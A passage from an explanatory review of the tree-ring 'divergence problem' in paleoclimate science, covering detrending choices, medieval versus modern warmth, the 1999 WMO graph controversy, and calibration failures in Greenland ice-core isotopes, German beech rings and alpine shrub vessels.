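In the north, the new curves removed about 40% of the original gap, the better choice of months 38% and the pooling 16%, leaving 6%. In the south, the curves alone removed two-thirds. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because earlier changes have more of the gap left to remove. A version of the new curves without the signal-free step gave results between the old and the new, so the improvement seems to come partly from the ban on rising curves and partly from the signal-free repetition.

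Switching from mean to maximum temperature helped much less here than in the Yukon. It reduced the typical size of the smoothed difference between tree-ring and thermometer temperatures from 0.72 to 0.70 °C in the north and from 0.81 to 0.74 °C in the south.

Sampling trees of all ages had a small and inconsistent effect on the trend. Kunz and colleagues compared the full sample at each site with only its oldest trees, choosing as many as there were at the matching old site. For 1984–2020, with the old detrending, the gap was larger for the oldest trees in the north (−0.97 against −0.86 °C) but smaller in the south (−0.66 against −0.74 °C). They list larger, mixed-age samples among the factors that reduce divergence, but their figures support this mainly for correlations, which were slightly higher with all the trees. Young trees can also make the segment-length curse worse.

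Elevation probably explains some of the original gap in the north. All but one of the old northern sites lay 221 to 822 m lower than the new ones. Temperature usually falls by 0.6 °C per 100 m of elevation, so summers at these lower sites were about 1 to 5 °C warmer and cold limited tree growth less. Between 1951 and 1983, temperature estimates from the old sites were off by 0.66 °C on average, compared with 0.32 °C for the new sites. In the south, where old and new sites lay at similar heights, tree rings from both matched summer temperature about equally well.

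The months with the strongest response varied with latitude. The three northernmost sites responded most strongly to May–August, most of the middle ones to July–August, and the two southernmost, Pikes Peak in Colorado and Mount Belknap in Utah, to August alone. April–September did not fit any site especially well. At Mount Belknap, the correlation was 0.40 for April–September and 0.64 for August.

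The pooled record from the five northern sites correlates at 0.76 with May to August temperature across a region from central Alaska to northern British Columbia. The regional thermometer average had warmed more than the average at the individual sites, and the pooled record tracked that warming.

### What stayed broken in the south

Records from the four southern sites now show the right amount of warming, or slightly too much, but they have become less reliable for distinguishing warm summers from cool ones. Their moving correlations with April to September temperatures fell towards the end of the twentieth century and for a time were no longer significant. Choosing the best months for each site kept the average correlation significant throughout. Pooling the sites made the decline worse, and the pooled record had no significant link with temperature in parts of the 1980s and 1990s.

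Choosing different months cannot explain this loss. Kunz and colleagues compared 1894–1957 with 1957–2020 and found that the correlations fell by similar amounts across the months and seasons.

Drought is the most likely cause of the gap. The largest shortfalls in the pooled southern record came in dry periods around 1960, in the 1980s and in the 2000s. The difference between tree-ring and thermometer temperatures also became more strongly correlated with the Palmer index, a measure of soil moisture calculated from rainfall and temperature. By the 1961–2020 period, that correlation covered large parts of the western and central United States.

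The Palmer evidence is weaker than it looks, because hot summers tend to be dry. Suppose that drought has no effect of its own on density, that density and temperature have correlation r, and that heat and dryness have correlation q. The correlation between the Palmer index and the gap (tree-ring minus measured temperature) is then

q · √((1 − r) / 2).

With q at 0.5, a fall in r from 0.7 to 0.3 raises this from 0.19 to 0.30. The link with drought would have strengthened regardless of what weakened the temperature signal.

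Ring widths from the same trees are better evidence. Their correlation with rainfall, which is measured independently of temperature, became significantly positive in the 1970s, as the drought explanation predicts. It is still unclear why the Dust Bowl drought of the 1930s seems to have affected the trees less than later droughts did.

A matching trend means little for the southern sites if wood density no longer matches summer temperature in individual years. Kunz and colleagues suggest that warming has raised the elevation at which trees could grow, while the existing trees have stayed where they were. These trees would form denser wood and be less limited by cold. If so, the southern density record rises because of warming but has become a poorer measure of temperature in any particular summer.

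### Did the analysts pick whatever closed the gap?

A researcher who tries many combinations of sampling and statistical choices and keeps the best fit will usually close the gap, whether or not the trees still record temperature. This risk is well known in the field because 15 groups working from the same ring widths made different choices at almost every step.

Kunz and colleagues chose each site's months by correlating year-to-year changes in density with year-to-year changes in temperature. Using changes removes the slow trend, so a set of months could not be chosen merely because it had warmed less. The gap in the trend still shrank. Chance is also unlikely to explain the improvement at Mount Belknap, where the correlation rose by 0.24 and its margin of error is roughly 0.07.

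This is a good safeguard, but they chose the months using all the years from 1894 to 2020 and kept none back for a test. They also found that the northern trees' response to spring and early summer has weakened since the 1960s, while the response to July and August has held steady or grown stronger. April to September may have suited the earlier period better than it suits the present. Part of the gap that the new months removed therefore came from a real change in how the trees respond, and using those months for the distant past means assuming that the trees responded then as they do today.

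The safeguard does not extend to detrending, which affected the gap more than the months did in the south and about as much in the north. *Warming-induced positive age trends challenge MXD detrending* (Esper, Büntgen and Torbenson) shows why, using 92 density series from 46 spruces near the top of the Brocken, a peak in Germany's Harz mountains, covering 1809 to 2020. Density normally declines slightly as a tree ages, but in these trees it rises, probably because their later rings formed in warm decades.

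The team detrended the tree-ring data in six ways, scaled each result to April–September temperatures for 1870–1950, and compared them in 2020. The table gives five of the results. The sixth, a regional curve from rings of every age, also fell short.

| Method | Tree-ring minus measured temperature in 2020 (°C) |
|---|---|
| Hugershoff curve | −1.38 |
| Signal-free curve that can rise | −1.14 |
| Declining curve, or a level line if density does not decline | −0.68 |
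| Regional curve, rings aged 50 to 140 only | −0.52 |
| Signal-free curve that cannot rise | +0.60 |

Depending on the detrending method, the same forest gives answers almost 2 °C apart. When the team compared only year-to-year changes, the correlations with temperature ranged from 0.786 to 0.789 across all six methods. Year-to-year agreement can therefore help to choose which months of temperature data to use, but it barely helps to identify the right detrending method. The ordinary correlation was no better a guide, since it was highest, at 0.85, for the method that exaggerated the warming.

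A level line misses part of the warming because the true ageing curve probably slopes down. If age alone would have lowered the density to 0.95 and warm summers raised it by 20%, the measured density is 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14, and a level line shows a rise of only 14%. The signal-free method is meant to recover the missing part, but in the Harz it overcorrected. Using differences instead of ratios reduced the overshoot, but then the program's iterations did not converge.

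Esper and colleagues conclude that nobody can justify these settings in advance, and that choosing the ones that best fit thermometer data amounts to overfitting. The tree-ring record is then no longer independent of the thermometer data it is meant to be compared with, and its margins of error are too small.

This criticism applies to the Rocky Mountain result, which used a detrending method close to the one that overshot in the Harz. The Rocky Mountain method had already been chosen in the Yukon study because it followed the recent warming best. Two of the nine Rocky Mountain sites, Canyon Lake and North Klondike, were also used in the Yukon study, so they cannot test the method independently.

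The other seven are a better check. The new curves improved the trend most at three sites, and two of these, Sunwapta in Alberta and Mount Belknap, were not part of the Yukon study. With the same months, the method also underestimated the measured warming by 0.90 °C in the north and 0.38 °C in the south, so it did not simply add warmth until the gap closed.

The nearly perfect northern result calls for some caution. With r at 0.76 and a warming of about 1 °C, as in the Yukon, scaling alone could make a reconstruction underestimate the warming by about 0.24 °C, even if the trees' response to temperature had never changed. The pooled northern record underestimated it by only 0.09 °C. Pooling may have averaged out most of the slow noise, or the detrending may have added a little warmth, but the correlations are not enough to determine which.

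A stronger test would fix the detrending method before checking how well its results match thermometer records, then apply it to forests that weren't used to choose it. Esper and colleagues plan something close to this, with ageing curves built only from rings that formed before about 1970. Siberia would be the most useful place to try it, because the original network showed its largest gap there. The gap in the Rocky Mountains was smaller from the start, so a method that closes it might still fail in Siberia.

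## Can the older part of the tree-ring record still be trusted?

If the rings of northern trees understate the warmth of the 1980s, they may also understate an earlier warm spell. Reconstructions would then make the Middle Ages look cooler than they were, and the present more unusual than it is. The dispute is mostly about the Medieval Warm Period, which researchers often place between about 950 and 1250.

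Whether the older rings can be trusted depends on what caused the divergence. If the cause was air pollution dimming the sunlight, the medieval rings are unaffected, because medieval air had no comparable pollution. D'Arrigo and colleagues claim more broadly that a divergence with human causes would directly affect only the last few decades of a reconstruction. That is true for pollution but not for heat or drought, which could also have affected the trees in a warm medieval summer.

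### Northern and southern trees over a thousand years

If northern trees had lost their temperature signal in some earlier century, their ring widths should have diverged from those of trees further south, as they did in the twentieth. In *Extra-tropical Northern Hemisphere land temperature variability over the past 1000 years*, Cook, Esper and D'Arrigo (2004) compared the northern and southern groups over the full length of their 14 ring-width records. According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, the two groups followed each other reasonably well back to the Middle Ages. They never separated before the twentieth century by nearly as much as they did after about 1950.

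The agreement between the two groups of trees is the main reply to the challenge, and it is good evidence that nothing like the recent divergence happened between about 1200 and 1900. But those centuries included the Little Ice Age, a long cool period. If heat or drought caused the divergence, northern trees would have behaved normally through most of those centuries, so the agreement is weak evidence about how the trees responded to hot summers. A failure that affected both groups at once would also not show up in the comparison.

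The Middle Ages would be a better test, but old wood is scarce. Only six of the 14 records go back to 831, when the reconstruction begins, and no more than ten cover any year before 1200. Cook and colleagues also sorted the trees by the shape of their ageing curves, which gave them two reasonably independent chronologies. From 1200 to 1990 the correlation between the two was 0.52, or 0.73 after smoothing over 50 years. Before 1200 it was 0.08, and smoothing did not improve it.

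The team thought the shortage of wood was the most likely reason, although the climate may also have varied more from place to place. Losing sites probably explains only part of the fall in correlation. With about seven sites in each chronology, a correlation of 0.52 between the averages implies a correlation of about 0.13 between single sites. Between 900 and 1100, when there were roughly three sites in one average and two in the other, the averages should still have correlated at about 0.27. Having fewer trees at each site could account for some of the remaining fall, but the calculation cannot rule out a change in how some of the trees responded.

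Cook and colleagues tested whether a handful of trees had created the warm spell that appears in their record between 960 and 1050. They deleted the parts of each chronology that had fewer than five ring measurements per year, which left as few as four sites in some years. The warm spell remained, and the shortened version had a correlation of 0.93 with the original over 831–1381. Two series that share most of their data will nearly always agree, so the test rules out little beyond an error from the thinnest samples. The team advised caution about the whole record before 1200.

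### Working around the gap

Many researchers who use the affected trees end the calibration before the divergence begins. For the Seward Peninsula in Alaska, researchers calibrated wood density on 1909–1950 and ended the reconstruction around 1970. For the Taymir Peninsula in Siberia, the calibration weakened when it included 1971–1989, so the team stopped it at 1970. The Alaskan calibration covered only 42 years, which leaves about four separate decades for judging how well the trees follow slow temperature changes.

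Stopping early also prevents a comparison of medieval rings with recent rings from the same forests. Researchers must instead compare tree-ring estimates for the past with thermometer readings for the present. Using this method, Cook and colleagues estimated that by 2000, land outside the tropics had probably become about 0.3 °C warmer than in any earlier period since 831. They note that this figure ignores the uncertainty in both data sets. It is also smaller than the amount by which some reconstructions underestimate recent temperatures. In the reconstruction that Rob Wilson and colleagues built from sites without local divergence, tree-ring estimates fell about 0.42 °C below thermometer readings between 1970 and 2000. If tree rings underestimated medieval temperatures by as much, the 0.3 °C margin would disappear.

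Other researchers have added a correction that raises the recent tree-ring estimates to match the thermometers. This lets them use every year, but the corrected decades are no longer independent evidence. Nobody knows whether earlier warm periods need the same correction.

Wilson left out the affected sites, but his reconstruction still showed only a little over half of the measured warming between 1970 and 2000. None of his data had been used in earlier hemispheric reconstructions, so the result is a useful independent check on them. However, it begins in 1750 and cannot show how warm the Middle Ages were. Extending it would require old wood from the same sites, and growth there may not have followed temperature in 1100 as it did in the twentieth century. Some sites will also pass the selection by chance, so the fit to the thermometer record will look better than it would on new data.

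### Fifteen groups, the same rings

Even if tree rings tracked temperature accurately, researchers could produce different temperature histories from the same rings. To measure how much the results vary, Büntgen and colleagues asked 15 groups to independently reconstruct Northern Hemisphere summer temperature over the past 2,000 years from the same nine sets of ring widths. Three sets came from North America, two from Europe and four from northern and inner Asia.

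The groups made different choices from the first step. Nine kept every series, while others removed short, duplicated or poorly matching ones, and one group used only 200 series from each site. Seven groups detrended with a signal-free version of the regional curve, and the rest used various other methods. Nine groups included all nine sites in their final reconstructions, five groups used seven sites, and one group used five sites.

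The average of the 15 results still followed measured temperature well, with a correlation of nearly 0.8 for 1794–2016, but the correlation for year-to-year changes was only about 0.5. After 1990, three reconstructions followed the measured warming closely and another three fell slightly short, while three were about 0.4 °C too cool for 1990–2000. All the groups used the same tree-ring data, so part of the divergence in this experiment came from the analysts' choices.

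The three reconstructions that kept up with recent warming may not be the best guides to the past. One included thermometer readings, so it was bound to match. That reconstruction and another detrended each tree separately, which erases slow changes in climate. The third had the smallest difference of all 15 between average temperatures before and after 1850. Büntgen and colleagues warn against choosing a detrending method only because it does well in the calibration years.

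Estimates for single years varied widely. The table gives two summers, as differences from the 1961–1990 average.

| Summer | Average of the 15 (°C) | Lowest (°C) | Highest (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 536, the coldest in the average | −1.54 | −3.36 | −0.38 |
| 2012, the warmest in the average | +0.84 | +0.22 | +1.67 |

Reconstructions scaled to a modern period agree closely there partly because of the scaling. When the team scaled all 15 reconstructions to 1961–1990, the results differed least during the recent warming and most in the sixth century. When the team scaled them to the cold years 536–565 instead, the sixth-century spread shrank and the twentieth-century spread grew.

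In nine of the 15 reconstructions, the warmest summer of the past 2,000 years falls between 1994 and 2016. This is a stronger result than a comparison of old trees with modern thermometers would give, because nearly all of these reconstructions compare trees with trees. Divergence makes recent rings understate recent warmth, so if it affected only modern trees, it could only make modern summers look less exceptional than they were. The result could still be wrong if medieval trees understated the warmth of their own time by more than modern trees do. The experiment cannot test for that, because the same failure would affect all 15 reconstructions.

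### Checks against other records

One way to look for such a failure is to compare ring widths with other evidence, such as volcanic eruptions, which test how trees respond to cold. All 15 reconstructions show cooling after the 24 largest eruptions of the past 2,000 years, so the trees were responding to cold summers throughout. No equally sharp natural event tests how trees respond to warm summers, which is the response in doubt.

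Büntgen and colleagues compared their average with a reconstruction that used only latewood density. The correlation was 0.63 since 1600, 0.55 since 1400, and 0.44 since 600. It is weaker over the longer periods partly because the density record has 15 sites after 1363 but only three before.

The team also compared the ring-width reconstruction with a 2019 reconstruction by the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international research group that combines many kinds of proxy from around the world. The correlation was 0.60 over the whole 2,000 years and about the same over the first thousand, when no modern warming could have inflated it. But the two are not fully independent, since the 2019 reconstruction also contains tree rings. From the mid-thirteenth century to about 1900, the ring-width reconstruction shows less cooling than the 2019 one. The team could not tell whether the cause was the methods,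 the mixture of proxies, or both. Ring widths may therefore understate medieval warmth relative to the cold centuries that followed, or the other proxies may overstate it.

An earlier reconstruction, *Highly variable Northern Hemisphere temperatures reconstructed from low- and high-resolution proxy data* (2005), raised the same doubt about slow changes. It took its slow variations from archives such as lake and ocean sediments, and its faster ones from tree rings. The result varied more from century to century than most previous reconstructions, and it agreed well with temperatures inferred from boreholes, where underground rock keeps a blurred trace of past surface warmth. Even with its warmer Middle Ages, this reconstruction showed temperatures around 1000–1100 that were similar only to those of the twentieth century before 1990.

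### Measuring density cell by cell

Blurring in X-ray measurements makes the density of narrow rings appear too low. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the cells themselves. They cut a slice of wood about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, stain and photograph it, and use software to outline each cell. They then calculate each cell's density from the share of its area that is wall.

Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues (2023), in *Fennoscandian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate*, did this for 188 living and dead Scots pines from northern Sweden and Finland. The record covers 1,170 years, with at least 20 trees for every year. They compared it with an existing X-ray density record from the same region. The table gives the share of the variation in summer temperature that each record explains.

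| Years | Cell measurements, May–August | X-ray density, June–August |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1899 | 81% | 63% |
| 1900–1959 | 73% | 66% |
| 1960 onwards | 74% | 57% |

The cell record kept most of its temperature signal after 1960. It also captured around 80% of both the warmest and the coldest summers, whereas an earlier pine record from the region had missed most of the warm ones. Detrending the data barely changed the results, which removes one of the largest sources of disagreement between analysts.

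Damage to the trees in 1902–1903 shows why the cell record does better than the X-ray record. Pines across the region lost much of their canopy that winter and spring, and their rings stayed narrow for years. The X-ray record made the following summers look too cold. The cell record kept tracking temperature because the damaged trees made fewer cells but built them normally.

The X-ray record shows exceptional warmth in 850–1100 and only above-average warmth at present, whereas the cell record shows a mildly warm medieval period and a much warmer present. The 100 warmest summers cluster in the Middle Ages in the X-ray record and in the past century in the cell record. At Torneträsk, in the same region, the corrected X-ray and ring-width records had put the summers of 900–1100 level with those of the late twentieth century, so the cell record would change the temperature history of one of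 the best-studied places in the field.

These results answer the original worry better than the other responses do, at least for this region. A record that follows the warm summers of the 2010s should also have registered a medieval summer that was as warm. The error in the older X-ray record made the Middle Ages look too warm, the opposite of what critics feared.

There are still reasons to be cautious about the cell record. Björklund and colleagues concede that better measurement alone can hardly explain such a large difference between the two records, even allowing for differences in the trees they contain. They also count the cell record's close match with 11 climate model simulations in its favour. The match is real evidence, because the trees and the models are independent. But researchers often use tree rings to check climate models, and a record preferred partly because it agrees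 with the models is less useful for this.

The result also appears to hold in a second region, the Yamal Peninsula in north-western Siberia. Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues (2024) report in *Fennoscandian AND Yamalian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate* that cell measurements from larches there confirm it, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

Edwards, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution and Frequency-Dependent Climate Signals in an Arctic Tree-Ring Temperature Reconstruction*, measured nearly 15 million cells in 57 spruces from the Firth River in Alaska, where ring widths stopped tracking summer temperature after 1950. The team calculated density in bands from 10 to 100 micrometres wide to imitate finer and coarser instruments. The dense latewood averaged 35 micrometres wide and was narrower than 80 micrometres in 96% of the rings. A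 coarse band therefore almost always includes some earlywood, so its density readings depend partly on ring width, which is a poor guide to temperature at this site.

With the finest band, reconstructed summer temperatures for 1150–1850 averaged 7.3 °C. They averaged 8.5 °C with a band of 80 thousandths and 8.7 °C in the original density record from the site. The fine measurements also showed more warming since 1850. As in Fennoscandia, the coarser data made the past look too warm.

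The finest record had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature from mid-July to mid-August. The team chose that season after trying every run of days up to 91 days long, so the figure is probably a little too high. The highest correlation for a run of whole months was 0.73. A line fitted to 1950–1985 predicted 1986–2021 with a CE of 0.31, and one fitted to the later period predicted the earlier one with a CE of 0.72. Both are positive, but the fit is weaker in the recent half. The moving correlation reached its lowest point in the 1990s and then recovered, and in a statistical test it varied no more than chance would produce.

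The Firth River record starts only in 1150, and its trees match one another poorly before 1200, so it covers little of the Medieval Warm Period. Cell measurements can reduce laboratory errors but cannot restore a signal that the tree never recorded. No one has yet measured cells across the whole northern network, so it is unclear how much of the hemispheric divergence came from coarse instruments.

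### The official assessments

The National Research Council reviewed the evidence for the US Congress in 2006. It had high confidence that the global average temperature was higher in the last few decades of the twentieth century than in any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It had less confidence in reconstructions for 900–1600 and very little in those for earlier times. The council considered it plausible that the Northern Hemisphere was warmer in the late twentieth century than at any time in the past thousand years. D'Arrigo and colleagues cite the report's concern that divergence challenges the uniformitarian assumption.

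The IPCC has since become more confident. Its latest report, the Sixth Assessment (2021), found with high confidence that global surface temperature had risen faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the past 2,000 years. It also found, with medium confidence, that the decade 2011–2020 was warmer than the most recent warm period lasting several centuries, around 6,500 years ago. Few tree-ring records reach back that far, so this finding depends mostly on other proxies.

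Continued warming has made the comparison with the Middle Ages less sensitive to errors in tree-ring temperature estimates. Two more decades of warming at the 1970–2000 rate of 0.32 °C per decade would have added about 0.6 °C to the 0.3 °C margin that Cook and colleagues estimated. Tree rings would then have to underestimate medieval temperatures by about 0.9 °C, twice the shortfall in Wilson's reconstruction, for the present not to be warmer. This calculation is rough, and a shortfall caused by heat might grow as summers get warmer. But the larger margin explains how scientists can doubt the details of medieval temperatures and still be fairly sure that the present is warmer.

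### The 1999 graph

Divergence became a public controversy because of a graph that did not show it. The graph appeared in a 1999 report of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, and showed several reconstructions of temperature over the past thousand years. For one of them, the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia had dropped the tree-ring data after 1960 and joined thermometer readings onto the proxy data.

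In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, somebody released about 1,000 of the unit's emails without permission. Phil Jones of the CRU had sent one of them, about the graph, on 16 November 1999. Wight (2010) quotes the email's opening, where Jones wrote that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps". "Mike" was the American climate scientist Michael Mann, who had published a reconstruction in *Nature*. The email also contained the phrase "hide the decline".

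The phrase referred to a decline in the temperatures estimated from northern tree-ring density. Briffa's team at the same university had described this decline in *Nature* the year before. Many people took the phrase to mean that global temperatures had fallen and scientists had covered it up, but thermometers showed warming over those years. According to Skeptical Science's *Climategate* article, Jones said by "trick" he meant a mathematical approach to solving a problem.

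The university commissioned an independent inquiry under Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (2010) found that the figure supplied to the WMO was misleading. The panel said the caption or text should have made plain that a reconstruction had been ended early and joined to thermometer data, though it did not object to either step in itself. *The Independent* reported that Geoffrey Boulton, a member of the panel, saw no intention to mislead, because the document explained the true position elsewhere.

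The review rightly distinguishes between disclosed and undisclosed cutoffs. A researcher who ends a calibration in 1960 and says so lets readers weigh the decision. On the WMO graph, thermometer readings replaced the tree-ring estimates exactly where the two disagreed. Readers saw a line that seemed to follow modern warming and had no way to know that the trees behind its medieval part had failed to follow it.

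On other points, the review found that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, that the research literature, including the unit's own papers, discussed divergence openly, and that the IPCC's 2007 report had not presented the tree-ring data misleadingly. But it found a consistent failure to be open enough. For example, the raw tree-ring data from Yamal had been hard to obtain until 2009, although the unit did not own them.

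In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report from a campaign group, Montford argued that the official investigations were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and took too little care to make their panels balanced and independent. These complaints concern how far to trust the panels' judgement of the scientists' conduct, but have little bearing on medieval temperatures, because Russell and colleagues stated that they offered no opinion on the validity of the science. They recommended that the unit publish enough information with each paper for other researchers to replicate the results.

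## Have other climate proxies lost their calibration?

Northern conifers are the best-known climate proxy with a calibration problem, but other proxies have had similar ones. Temperature estimates from oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice captured only about half of the cooling of the last ice age. Beeches in Germany grow faster than their climate can explain, and the wood vessels of an alpine shrub stopped following summer temperature in the 1990s.

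### Greenland ice

Snow contains less heavy oxygen where the air is colder. Laboratories report the amount as δ18O, the difference between a sample's ratio of heavy to light oxygen and that of a standard, in parts per thousand (‰). To convert δ18O to degrees, researchers need to know how much it changes per degree. No thermometer record covers a change as large as the end of an ice age, so they compared different places. *Validity of the temperature reconstruction from water isotopes in ice cores* (Jouzel, Alley and colleagues, 1997) describes a straight-line relation between the average δ18O of snow or rain and the average temperature where it falls. The relation is particularly close over Greenland and Antarctica.

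Werner, Mikolajewicz and colleagues (2000), in *Borehole versus isotope temperatures on Greenland*, give the slope of that line in Greenland today as 0.67‰ per degree. Researchers had generally assumed that δ18O would fall along the same line when a single place cooled. Ice that formed at the summit of the ice sheet in the coldest part of the last ice age, over 18,000 years ago, has a δ18O 6 to 8‰ lower than today's snow. At a slope of 0.67‰ per degree, a drop of 7‰ would mean that the summit was about 10 °C colder.

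The temperature of the ice provided a check. The ice sheet is about 3 km thick at the summit, and heat moves through it so slowly that the deep ice is still cold from the ice age. In *Temperature, accumulation, and ice sheet elevation in central Greenland through the last deglacial transition*, Cuffey and Clow (1997) used temperatures measured down a borehole 3,054 m deep. They converted the δ18O record to a history of surface temperature with a trial slope, and used a model of heat and ice flow to calculate how warm the ice at each depth should be now. They adjusted the slope to match the calculated temperatures to the measured ones as closely as possible. The slope could differ between four periods, two of which gave almost the same value and share a row in the table.

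| Source of the slope | δ18O change per degree (‰) | Cooling implied by a 7‰ drop (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between places today | 0.67 | 10 |
| Borehole, more than 8,000 years ago | 0.33 | 21 |
| Borehole, 8,000 to 500 years ago | 0.25 | 28 |
| Borehole, last 500 years | 0.47 | 15 |

The second row applies to the ice age, so using the old slope had halved the estimated cooling. *Large arctic temperature change at the Wisconsin-Holocene glacial transition* (Cuffey, Clow and colleagues, 1995) had already found that the coldest periods were probably 21 °C colder than today. At a second borehole on the summit, *Greenland palaeotemperatures derived from GRIP bore hole temperature and ice core isotope profiles* (Johnsen, Dahl-Jensen and colleagues, 1995) found a warming of 22 °C at the end of the ice age.

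Both borehole studies took the shape of the temperature history from δ18O and only the size of the changes from the borehole, so they are not fully independent of the proxy they were correcting. Gases trapped in the ice provide another check. When the surface warms abruptly, the ice at the depth where air bubbles close stays cold for about a century, and heavier gas molecules drift towards the colder end. Krinner and Werner (2003), in *Impact of precipitation seasonality changes on isotopic signals in polar ice cores*, report that the gas and borehole methods both indicate that the summit was about 20 °C colder during the ice age than it is today.

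A check against recent centuries would not have revealed the error. Cuffey, Alley and colleagues had earlier calibrated δ18O with borehole temperatures, using mostly the fluctuations of the last several centuries, and their result seemed to agree with the slope found by comparing different places. The climate of those centuries was much closer to today's than the ice-age climate was.

### Why the slope was wrong

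The leading explanation is that the season of snowfall changed. δ18O depends on the temperature when snow falls, so a season without snow doesn't affect it. In the invented example below, the year has a warm half and a cold half, and both cool by 20 °C. Winter's share of the snow also falls from a half to a tenth.

| | Summer (°C) | Winter (°C) | Average for the year (°C) | Average weighted by snowfall (°C) |
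|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −15 | −40 | −27.5 | −27.5 |
| Ice age | −35 | −60 | −47.5 | −37.5 |
| Change | −20 | −20 | −20 | −10 |

The ice would show only 10 °C of the 20 °C of cooling, because the coldest months have almost dropped out of the record.

Werner and colleagues tested this explanation in a climate model that tracks heavy oxygen through the atmosphere. In the simulated ice age, the summit received less than 1 mm of precipitation a month in winter. The slope over time at the summit was 0.23‰ per degree, compared with 0.58 between places today. When the team weighted temperatures by snowfall, the slope over time rose to 0.41 and the slope between places was 0.53, so the change in the seasonal timing of snowfall accounted for more than half of the difference. Cooler tropical seas and changes in the temperature difference between the surface and the clouds each had a small effect.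 The moisture sources hardly changed.

The model's δ18O fell by only 3.7‰, about half the drop in the real ice. Older simulations had found no notable change in the seasonal timing of snowfall, but in a comparison of 13 climate models, eight produced the same kind of change as this one.

The slope between places can also overstate past cooling. *Magnitude of isotope/temperature scaling for interpretation of central Antarctic ice cores* attributes the Greenland problem to the ice sheet's position beside a highly variable weather front, and concludes that the slope is probably safe to use in central Antarctica. In 2021, Buizert, Fudge and colleagues found otherwise in *Antarctic surface temperature and elevation during the Last Glacial Maximum*. The slope there, 0.80‰ per degree, implies that East Antarctica was about 9 °C colder in the ice age, but borehole temperatures and a separate method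 based on how snow compacts into ice gave about 4 to 7 °C.

Air a few hundred metres above the Antarctic surface is warmer than the surface, and δ18O follows the temperature of that air, where the snow forms. If the surface cooled by less than usual relative to that air, δ18O would exaggerate the surface cooling. Buizert and colleagues consider this explanation, which does not involve the season of snowfall, physically plausible but do not claim to have proved it. In West Antarctica, the slope of δ18O against temperature between places gave about the right temperature change.

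### Beeches that grow too fast

Recent rings in the German beeches that Scharnweber and colleagues studied are too wide for the climate they grew in, whereas recent rings in northern conifers show too little warming. These beech rings are a proxy for early-summer drought, so anyone who calibrates them without accounting for the extra growth will confuse it with the effect of moisture.

The main suspected cause is nitrogen from polluted air, which now falls on the region at about 20 kg per hectare each year. Nitrogen is the nutrient in shortest supply in most forests. Carbon dioxide may also contribute, but experiments that raise its concentration around growing trees have given ambiguous results. Forest management is a third possibility. Heavy felling during and after the Second World War gave the remaining trees more light, and the team excluded trees whose rings showed the resulting growth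 surge. They identified the surge with the help of an unmanaged forest on the island of Vilm, which doesn't show it.

To measure the extra growth, the team sorted the rings into 25-year age groups and followed each group through the calendar years. Growth rose after 1890 in trees of every age, peaked in the 1990s and then levelled off. The team averaged these trends into one curve and divided each tree's ring widths by it. Evidence from outside the rings supports the diagnosis. Weather records show no trend that would explain the rise, and beeches in long-term forest plots added as much as 77% more wood by volume over the same period.

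The correction can make the Middle Ages look drier or wetter, depending on what it replaces. Suppose medieval rings average 1.20 mm and modern rings 2.00 mm in trees of the same age, and pollution has made the modern rings 25% wider than they would be from climate alone.

| Treatment | Modern width used (mm) | Medieval growth compared with modern |
|---|---|---|
| One ageing curve, no correction | 2.00 | 0.60 |
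| Separate ageing curves for old and modern wood | each group compared with itself | 1.00 |
| One ageing curve, extra growth removed | 1.60 | 0.75 |

Researchers had usually chosen separate curves, so the corrected reconstruction shows a stronger medieval drought than earlier ones did, with the years 1000–1200 about one standard deviation drier than the twentieth-century average.

That figure depends heavily on the size of the correction. If pollution had made the invented modern rings 50% wider, the medieval value would be 0.90 instead of 0.75, and most of the drought would disappear. The corrected chronology passed its verification tests, while two versions with traditional detrending had negative scores for 1958–2014. But the correction removes any rise in growth since 1890, and the drought index had no trend, so part of this success resulted from the correction itself.

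Historical documents provide a check on the reconstruction that does not depend on modern trees. The wettest summer in the reconstruction is 1342, which written sources also place among the wettest of the past thousand years in central Europe. This match supports the reconstruction's year-to-year changes more than its average level. Other tree-ring studies also found severe medieval drought in north-central Europe, but reconstructions from southern Sweden and the Alps show wet summers in the same period, so the strength of the drought is less well established than the extra modern growth.

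### Alpine shrubs after 1990

Shrubs grow above the treeline, where there are no tree rings to use as a climate record. In *Vessels in a Rhododendron ferrugineum (L.) population do not trace temperature anymore*, Piccinelli, Francon and colleagues (2023) studied alpenrose, an evergreen shrub, at about 2,550 m in the Italian Alps. Its wood contains vessels, the tubes that carry water, which tend to be wider when the growing season is warm. The team measured the vessels in each annual ring of nine plants and compared their size with daily weather station records.

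In 1960–1989, vessel size had a correlation of 0.80 with the temperature from early May to early September. In 1990–2019, it had no significant correlation with that year's growing-season temperature over any period from 10 to 150 days long. The best correlation for ring width in the same plants fell only from 0.65 to 0.48.

With 30 years in each period, a difference as large as the fall for ring width would turn up by chance about one time in three. The fall for vessel size is unlikely to be chance. A correlation over 30 years has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, and even a fall from 0.80 to 0.36 would happen by chance less than one time in 100. These probabilities are somewhat too low, because the team chose 1990 as the dividing line after looking at moving correlations, and 0.80 is the highest correlation among the many seasons they tried.

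The result surprised the team because researchers expect measurements of individual cells to be steadier than ring widths. In the Scandinavian pines described earlier, the cell measurements kept most of their temperature signal after 1960. In the shrubs, the average correlation in vessel size between plants rose from 0.22 before 1990 to 0.45 afterward. Some shared influence still controlled vessel size, but it was no longer summer temperature.

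Summer drought is an unlikely cause, because the plants grow on a north-facing slope and, after 1990, their vessels were smaller in years with a wet July. Piccinelli and colleagues suggest late frosts, winter drought, or thawing of the frozen ground, which would change the supply of water and nutrients. They could not test any of these, because nobody had recorded the weather or the ground temperature at the site. The weather station is 33 km away and about 750 m lower. The study sampled nine plants from one slope, so it is unclear whether shrubs elsewhere have changed in the same way.

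### Comparing the failures

| Proxy | What went wrong | Effect on the estimates | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice | Calibration from differences between places, applied to changes over time | Ice-age cooling about half its true size | Borehole temperatures and trapped gases |
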